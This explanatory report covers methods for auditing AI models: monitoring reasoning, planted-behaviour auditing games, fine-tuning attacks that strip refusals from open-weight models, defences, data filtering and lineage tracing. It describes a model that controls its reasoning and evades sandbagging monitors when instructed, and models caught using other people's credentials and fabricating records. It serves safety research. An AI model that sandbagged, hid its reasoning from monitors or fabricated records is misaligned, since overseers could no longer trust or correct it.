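A model's written reasoning became weaker evidence of misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested whether a second model could detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning alone, and the second model did worse than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Astra tends to write less and often leaves out the incriminating part. It also has more control over what it writes. OpenAI asked models to reason under restrictions such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about something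 other than the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

Astra evaded even monitors designed to detect sandbagging when OpenAI instructed it to sandbag without getting caught. This shows that Astra can do so when instructed, but not that it tends to. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In a test of sabotage in OpenAI's code, a sensitive monitor with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning detected nearly every attempt. OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased, but is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly during training.

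If this trend continues, auditors will have to reinterpret some results that look reassuring. A fall in the share of transcripts that mention a test could mean that a model recognises fewer tests, or that it writes about them less. OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol has this weakness. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol even after OpenAI removed cases where either model mentioned a test, but this doesn't exclude cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

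Auditors will also need more access. Watching actions can catch a model that deletes files, but a sandbagging model gives a wrong answer, just as a weak model would. The remaining options are to fine-tune the model or examine its internals, and most outside evaluators of closed models can't do either. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says the results make it more important to have auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning. Evaluators need permission even to read that reasoning, and Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol.

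### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

The main objection to auditing games is that researchers plant the behaviours, which may make them easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, while a tendency that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. A model that sandbags to protect its own goals might also resist the fine-tuning that unlocked Cedar.

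Planted behaviours could also be harder to find than those a model develops on its own. AISI's red team directly trained its models to underperform, so the models could do so without writing out a plan. A model that reasoned its way to failing a test might leave that plan in its written reasoning. The red team also chose tasks and habits to confuse the investigators, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do.

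AuditBench shows that the way a behaviour is planted strongly affects how often auditors find it. For the same 14 behaviours, average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which combination produces behaviours most like those that arise naturally, so an auditor can't use any of these figures to estimate her chance of finding a natural one. Auditing games are more useful for exposing particular weaknesses, such as when AISI's blue team mistook harmless quirks for deceit.

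Investigators have also found concealment that nobody planted. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, working with large computing budgets, caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. In peralice's tests of Fable 5.2, some flagged runs at first looked like grading errors, but closer reading showed that the model had reported slightly different numbers from those in its code. These cases show that searches can find unplanted concealment, but not how much they miss.

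### Searching models with open weights

Anyone with suitable hardware can run all of these searches on an open-weight model. Taylor et al. and Sheshadri et al. also released their altered models, so investigators can practise on models whose concealed behaviour is known.

Searching for concealed behaviour is valuable when someone other than the developer supplies the model. A redistributor could download an open model, add a backdoor and publish the result as an improved version. Whoever examines that version can usually compare it with the original. AISI barred its blue team from working out which models the red team had started from, because this comparison would have made the game too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that only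 used prompts.

A difference from the original shows only that somebody changed the model, which most redistributors do for good reasons. Finding a backdoor's trigger can be much harder than finding a difference. Oak's "password" was an indentation of two spaces instead of the usual four in the description of its tools, which few testers would think to vary. If the original developer planted the backdoor, there may be no clean version to compare the model with.

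## Testing open weights under the changes that users can make

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, so an audit of the published file covers a version that a serious attacker would probably not use. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b refused to answer a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and so scored zero. After Wallace and colleagues trained the refusals away, the model beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

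Developers of open-weight models have often estimated potential harm by reporting how often the released model refuses dangerous requests. Users can remove that safeguard, and many don't even have to do it themselves. In their paper on open weights, Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

The auditor therefore has to estimate the worst model that a realistic user could make from the released one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such tests a crucial step for open releases, although in 2025 Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing them beforehand. In symbols, she wants to find

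W = max H(m), over all changes m with C(m) ≤ B and A(m) ≥ 0.9 × A₀

Here H(m) is how harmful the model is after change m, C(m) is what the change costs, and B is the attacker's budget. A(m) is the model's general ability after the change, and A₀ is its ability before. The factor of 0.9 means that the model can lose up to a tenth of that ability. Nobody can try every possible change, so the worst result an auditor finds is a lower bound on W.

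### The choices behind a tampering test

An attacker's resources include skill, data and time as well as money. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. They also assumed this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. Testers would need a separate test for an attacker with a few hundred dollars, who could do much less.

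The auditor then chooses which kinds of change to test. Most research has studied fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safeguards, including pruning (deleting parts of the network), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) and merging two models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that defences built to resist fine-tuning also failed against simpler changes, so a test should cover several kinds.

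Each kind of change has settings, such as how long to train, and a poor choice can make a weak safeguard look strong. Suppose 5% of settings defeat a safeguard. An auditor who tries 40 settings at random has about an 87% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87). If only 1% of settings work, the chance falls to about 33%. An auditor who tries only one or two settings therefore learns very little. A search program that learns from earlier trials should do better than random choice.

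She also needs a measure of harm. She can score whether the altered model complies with dangerous requests, which suits a safeguard that relies on refusals, or whether it can do dangerous tasks, which is closer to the claim about pathogens. Finally, she limits how much general ability the model may lose. Two of the main studies made these choices very differently:

| Choice | *TamperBench* | Wallace and colleagues |
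|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Full access to the weights; 40 search trials per attack | Expert team with, for example, a seven-figure computing budget |
| Kinds of change | Eight kinds of fine-tuning and one that alters internal values while the model runs | Mainly further reinforcement learning, with tools |
| Search over settings | Automatic | OpenAI's own training methods, with some tuning |
| Measure of harm | Whether answers to harmful requests are compliant, specific and convincing | Scores on biology and hacking tests |
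| Limit on lost ability | At most a 10% relative fall on a general test | No fixed limit; a check that general scores held up |

### What TamperBench found

*TamperBench* tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering. For each pair of model and attack, a program used 40 trials to search for the most harmful result, as scored from 0 to 1 on StrongREJECT. A result counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% of its original value.

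Worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for all 21 models, including the five with defences. For ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

One attack produced the highest score on 14 of the models, so an auditor who ran only that attack would have underestimated the worst case for the other seven. In a smaller test of two larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93 after malicious fine-tuning, both higher than the scores of their 8-billion-parameter relatives under the same kind of attack. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that larger models are more resistant to such attacks.

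These scores are good evidence that refusals don't survive tampering, but much weaker evidence that the altered models are dangerous, because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. Even the smallest model scored above 0.74, and a model of that size is unlikely to know much that would help someone make a pathogen. To assess the pathogen claim, the auditor would also have to test what the altered model can do.

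### The cost of searching, and the limit on lost ability

The main experiment covered 21 models and nine attacks with 40 trials for each pair, which makes up to 21 × 9 × 40 = 7,560 runs, or 360 per model. If each run took an hour on one graphics processor, testing one model would take up to 15 days, and all 21 would take up to 315 days. Real runs vary in length, and larger models need more processors. For their two larger models, the researchers cut the search to 30 trials and tried only one or two attacks.

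The limit on lost ability keeps the search from selecting models that score as harmful but are nearly useless. Under the 10% rule, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, originally 59%, had to stay above about 53%. When the researchers removed the limit and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning cut accuracy to 18%. The resulting model complied with harmful requests but had lost most of the knowledge that might have made its answers useful.

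The 10% limit is still somewhat arbitrary. Loosening it to 20% raised the harmfulness scores further, especially for two small Qwen models. A general test can also reject a model that an attacker would use, since someone who wants help with virology won't mind if the model has become worse at law and history. The researchers acknowledge that an attack could succeed without meeting their limit. An auditor can deal with this by reporting the worst case at several limits and measuring ability in the hazardous field separately.

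MMLU-Pro worked fairly well as a stand-in for other abilities. When tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI's test covered one model, gpt-oss-120b, in much more depth. Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. With some tuning, this brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its general science scores. They then trained it further for biology and hacking, as an attacker might.

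For biology, the researchers combined public and private question sets and added practice in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early tests had shown the model was furthest behind human experts at this. The altered model did well on written biology questions but still fell short of experts at fixing protocols. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below o3 on the others.

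Separate tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, were slightly less reassuring. Across four automated tests, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average. In its model card, OpenAI says SecureBio found the model below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Both could be true, since SecureBio also tried design tasks and manual red-teaming. The difference matters because OpenAI was using o3 as a reference point for a model below its High threshold.

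Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for hacking on 264 practice challenges, but the gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals could not help. Web browsing provided useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

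Better supporting software might correct some of those weaknesses, so the hacking result is less convincing as an upper limit on what the model can do. However, the team tried several other ways to improve performance, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own computers could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network probably couldn't.

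Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune those three models or give them the same tools. The three could therefore become more capable than their scores suggest, and the test probably exaggerated any lead that gpt-oss had. This makes the comparison a cautious measure of what gpt-oss added, but it doesn't show the most harm anyone could do with the other three. SecureBio also could not test Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because they came out too late.

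OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the team for an hour. OpenAI says the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on protocol errors and a new test whose questions had never been online.

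OpenAI rejected three of the reviewers' urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little gain from doing it for the rest. That may be right, but extra attempts could only have raised the estimate of the most an attacker might achieve. The review was useful, but reading a draft and asking questions for an hour is a poor substitute for having a second team repeat the fine-tuning.

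Wallace and colleagues acknowledge they may not have reached the model's maximum ability. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. They also didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some had margins of error several points wide. OpenAI kept the altered models private, so outsiders can't examine them, but they can try to reach a higher level of ability with the released weights.

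### Why claims of resistance shrink

If tampering removes refusals so easily, a developer might try to train a model to resist it. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this after the main training. Some simulate an attack during this later training and adjust the weights so that the attack fails. Others scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other teams test the defences, even the best resist only several hundred training steps. Part of the gap could come from the different units, because 8,000 examples processed 16 at a time make only 500 steps. But the units can't explain all of it. The UK AI Security Institute says a few dozen examples can undo current methods within minutes.

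A defence can look strong if its creators test it only against a weak attack. *TamperBench* tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, one of them cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But against a full-strength version of the attack, neither defence kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any of the three models tested.

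Some defences resist tampering by damaging the model. Tamper attack resistance, which held up best in the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues, also lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12 in *TamperBench*. But even before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from not answering in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. Few people would choose such a model, and an attacker could download the undefended Llama instead.

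Honest researchers can still overstate how well their defence resists attack, because they choose which attacks to test and know best the ones they designed it to stop. A second team has more reason to look for attacks they missed. An auditor should therefore treat a developer's resistance figure as a claim to test, and ask for the number of examples, the number of steps and the range of settings behind it.

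### Filtering the training data

Training a finished model to hide its knowledge leaves much of that knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning can recover it. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data.

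They started with a list of terms drawn from about 24,000 biology documents. Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the main training text. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small trained classifier, which could keep harmless ones in the training text. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss of ability outside biology on standard tests.

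O'Brien and colleagues measured biology knowledge with multiple-choice questions meant as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The original test was seriously flawed, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the tested models never saw the choices side by side.

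The filtered models did poorly on these questions, as intended, even after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the comparison defences, which were added after training. One of these was circuit breaking, the technique called representation rerouting in the unlearning experiments. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the biology knowledge after the same fine-tuning.

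Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. They then asked their own models these questions with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well with the summary. An attacker with the right documents can therefore supply what the filter removed by pasting in text or connecting the model to a search tool. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

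This weakness is less serious if the attacker has to find the documents himself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the same material without the model. But a model might still save the attacker time by combining many papers, or by explaining them if he is a beginner. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do. The same could be true of models, which would make a filtered model less useful for this research. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

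Data may limit attackers more than computing does. The longest fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a person who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. But building the biology dataset and its accompanying tests cost other researchers over $200,000. Genuinely dangerous data could be harder to assemble because it would require real expertise. That might deter a lone novice, but it might not deter the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined, who has a seven-figure budget and the means to collect specialist data.

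OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous biology from the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction, and gpt-oss still matched o4-mini on biology tests. A model can learn plenty from half a dataset, which may explain why the results differ from O'Brien's. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on details that developers rarely publish.

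The method also suits some risks better than others. It seems to work for precise technical knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. It has not reliably stopped models from producing toxic text, which requires no special facts. In cybersecurity, removing material on attacks could also remove what defenders need to know.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute consider training-data filtering and full-access audits the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models. Their institute co-produced the filtering study, so this endorsement is not independent. O'Brien and colleagues, who built the filtered models, also ran the attacks on them, an arrangement that has led to inflated claims of resistance elsewhere. They say that other attacks might work better than theirs, and they have released the models so that anyone can test them. *TamperBench* can run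 such tests, but its published results cover only refusal-based defences.

### What a passed test would establish

Suppose the auditor tests a filtered model before its release. She tries nine kinds of change with 40 settings each, spends up to $50,000 on data and computing, and repeats the biology tests with relevant papers in the prompt. No altered copy that keeps 90% of its general ability does much better on the biology tests than the original. She can report that the known methods she tried, within that budget, did not make this model substantially more capable in biology. That finding would be valuable because many would-be attackers have less money and skill than she does.

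She couldn't report that the model is safe from tampering, because her result doesn't cover an attacker with $1 million or one who uses a method that researchers discover next year. It also depends on her biology tests, which may not measure what would help a novice in a laboratory. If the model fails the test, the conclusion is firmer, because one altered copy that does the dangerous task within the budget shows that an attacker can make such a copy, even if many other attempts didn't work.

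Casper and colleagues describe several problems that make it hard to interpret a model's passing a test. Researchers have not agreed on a unit for the attacker's effort. They measure it in training steps, tokens, computing or working time, and a model could look resistant by one measure and weak by another. They also haven't established how much resistance is enough. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, which would deter almost nobody who already had the data.

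Researchers have also not yet tested tamper-resistant training against determined attackers who use pruning, merging, quantisation or distillation (training a second model to imitate the first). They know little about how much small changes can improve an open model's abilities, as opposed to removing its refusals. A few examples of good reasoning, or software that makes a model reason for longer, can raise its performance well above what the developer advertised.

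Testing every combination would take too much computation. If each of the auditor's 360 runs were as long as the longest attacks on the filtered models, she would need about 12,000 processor-hours for one fairly small model. She could avoid most of that computation if researchers knew which attacks were redundant, but they don't yet. A defence that stops one attack often fails against another, and the choice of fine-tuning data alone can change the result greatly. For now, she has to choose between many short attacks and a few long ones, and her report should say which she chose.

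The last of these problems is the number of models. Sites such as Hugging Face host many, receive new ones constantly, and already struggle to find those that break their rules. A search of 360 runs is feasible for an important release, but nobody could repeat it for every altered copy that users later upload.

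## Assessing an open model and its derivatives after release

A worrying result from a tampering test isn't enough to decide whether a developer should publish a model, because people may already be able to get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, existing open models and other tools such as search engines.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. The company released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than others already available.

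### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Withholding a new model barely hinders a criminal who can already download an equally capable one, but it does hinder a hospital that wants to run the model without sending patient records to an outside company, and researchers who want to study it. A rule that considered only what the new model can do might block a release that added no danger.

Comparing a new open model with an existing model is fair only if attackers can use the existing model as freely as the new one. A closed model has safeguards on its developer's servers, so an open model that matches its test scores still adds some risk.

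Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose the best open model gives a novice a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task, and developers consider an increase of two percentage points acceptable. Five successive releases, each compared with the one before, could raise the chance to 20%, although nobody approved doubling it.

An auditor can guard against this by comparing the model with both the best current open model and a fixed baseline, such as what novices could do with the tools available in January 2025. A limit on the total increase would be harder to enforce, because companies in several countries contribute to it, and the one whose release would cross the limit may have added no more than its competitors did.

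Each company also sets its own standard. Özcan and colleagues say that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They want shared standards that set stricter conditions for more capable models. Without such standards, marginal risk is a poor test for a long series of releases, even though it is a sensible test for a single one.

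### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can learn more before publishing the weights by widening access gradually. It might start with a small group of testers, then offer the model to everyone through its own servers. It could also let customers fine-tune the model there. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using fine-tuning access as a trial would not normally restrict the data customers train on, because it wants to see what people will do once they have the weights.

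They also describe three technical arrangements that give users part of a model, or a copy with limits on its use:

- In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the network's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and researchers don't know how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share that stays hidden. The method is also slow, because the two computers have to exchange data for every token.
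- Hardware locking ties a model to certified, secure hardware. The special equipment may cost too much for smaller developers.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish an encrypted model but keep the only means of encrypting inputs for it, so every user would still need the developer. Existing software can handle tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

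Casper and colleagues expect the last two to be useful only in niche applications. Offering the model on a server first and publishing the weights later is much simpler, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI took this approach with Kimi K3. It opened access on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

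One test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

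Defenders had a few days' notice that a model able to attack small, weakly defended networks would soon be available to download. The simulation has no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to the network. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, so they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on the browser test alone. Four days would also have left Moonshot little time to reconsider if the result had been worse.

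Few developers report staging the release of their open models. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open text models of 2025, though some developers may have done it without saying so.

### Government tests of Chinese open models

The US centre CAISI has repeatedly tested Chinese models whose weights are public. (The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes.)

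In 2025, CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, found that DeepSeek's models trailed US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, the US commerce secretary said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but readers have good reason to want a second evaluator when a government tests its rivals' products.

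CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier across cybersecurity, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek's model was still cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

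Outside testing can also check a developer's claims. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 percentage points on this test but by only 12 on a well-known public one. Contamination of the public test might explain the smaller gap, although the two tests also measure different skills.

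In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI tried to get past the refusals only with prompts, and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The results are informative about casual users, but a determined attacker would tamper with the model to remove its refusals.

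UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, giving each model five attempts at each task. It paired each open model with the closed model whose results were most similar, then compared their release dates. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

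These results led to a headline estimate of 4 to 7 months for the two models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not itself at the frontier.

UK AISI capped each attempt at the short tasks at 2.5 million tokens, which can hide newer models' abilities. With a cap of 50 million, the same closed models were still the closest matches to the open models. The institute made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

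### What the lag is worth to an auditor

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For cybersecurity alone, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The estimates differ considerably, even for the same model:

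| Evaluator | Open model | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, via Signal and Syntax | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several fields combined | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
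| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 |

(CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled, and the lags in its two rows follow from the release dates.)

Some tests by companies suggest a smaller gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in test websites, the best result in a comparison with GLM-5.3 and five closed models. The comparison included no Anthropic models, and every model worked inside the testing company's own hacking software. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that in a test by the company Vals, DeepSeek's model completed 73% of tasks on simulated networks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only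 trusted partners can use.

Other evidence suggests the gap is widening. In October 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis moved 60% of the weight in its index to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The best open model then available for download scored 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The new index also gives more weight to agents' practical work, so private questions may not be the only reason for the large gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter controls on chips, and on copying from closed models, could increase the lag to nine months.

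Even a rough estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones gives auditors some warning. When an auditor finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, she can expect it to appear within several months in a downloadable model, which has no enforceable safeguards. In that time, software companies can fix flaws, and she can prepare a sandbox, tests and human baselines for the open model.

UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in AI models' cyber ability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of 4 to 7 months would put open models at the same level between August and November, but the institute cautions that it can't use this estimate to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Because the lag is an average over many tasks, an open model could catch up sooner on the one skill that matters for a particular threat.

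Price also matters. A run of The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy 71 runs with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. Repeated runs help with steps that the model completes occasionally, but not with steps it can never complete.

### OpenAI's public contest

Public weights also let far more people test a model than any institute employs. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it started a red-teaming contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, with $500,000 in prizes. Entrants had to find vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before, according to *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025). OpenAI was interested in reward hacking, deception, sandbagging, data leaks through tools, and manipulation of the model's written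 reasoning.

A prize for novelty encourages people to look where the developer didn't, but gives them little reason to measure how common a known fault is or check whether an old attack still works. Weedon notes that the contest did not emphasise familiar harms, such as misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. She also wanted OpenAI to explain how it would decide which findings to act on.

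OpenAI hoped that each new issue found in the gpt-oss contest would become a reusable test and lead to a stronger defence. Because the weights were already public, the contest could be most useful for later models and for people who build their own filters around gpt-oss.

### Tracing altered copies

The model that causes harm may be an altered copy of the one released. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. An auditor who finds an unfamiliar model will want to know which model it came from and how it was changed. Researchers have three main ways to find out.

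A model watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a model or a single copy of it. Some watermarks leave a statistical pattern in the model's output, but they depend on the software that chooses each token, and a user can replace that software. Watermarks in the weights are more durable. A developer can train the model to respond to a secret prompt in a distinctive way, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. Fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and pruning can make watermarks undetectable. Some noise patterns survive much of this, but distillation can still defeat them because it trains a different model.

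Heritage inference aims to determine whether models are related without relying on an embedded mark. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a copy's weights still resemble its parent's in a way that those of separately trained models do not. Statistical tests can detect this resemblance, and researchers have reconstructed model family trees from weights alone.

Comparing one pair of models takes little computation, but n models make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 models make about 50 million. At one second per pair, a single computer would take 579 days to compare them all. Doubling the number of models roughly quadruples the work, and hosting sites may receive thousands of new models a day. The number of errors also grows with the number of pairs. If the test wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, it would produce about 5,000 false matches among the 50 million pairs.

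A site could instead compare each upload with about 200 well-known original models, which would take only 2 million comparisons. That would usually identify the original model but not the intermediate copy in which somebody added a backdoor. Current methods also work poorly on models merged from several parents, distilled models whose design differs from the original's, and models whose origin someone has disguised.

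In proof of training, a developer uses cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge proofs to show, without revealing its data, that it followed a stated procedure, such as leaving out a certain set of documents. These proofs still take too much computation for a large training run, and they suit simple facts, such as whether a document was in the training data, better than complicated safety training. Someone who adds a backdoor to a model is also unlikely to volunteer a proof.

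The UK AI Security Institute compares methods for tracing a model's lineage to fingerprints, which help the police even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving them. It thinks the main obstacle to using these methods is getting distribution sites to build them in. An auditor who finds a fault in the original model could use a correct record of its derivatives to decide which to test first.

Uncertain ancestry also complicates government restrictions. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it is unclear how the order applies to fine-tuned versions or to models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. They ask whether it could affect Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose training has relied heavily on DeepSeek's models.

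### The same weights at different hosts

Many people use open models through a hosting company, and the same published weights can produce different answers on different hosts. One host may store the weights less precisely to save memory, set a lower limit on input length, choose tokens more randomly, or add its own instructions and filters. Safety results are especially sensitive to these choices.

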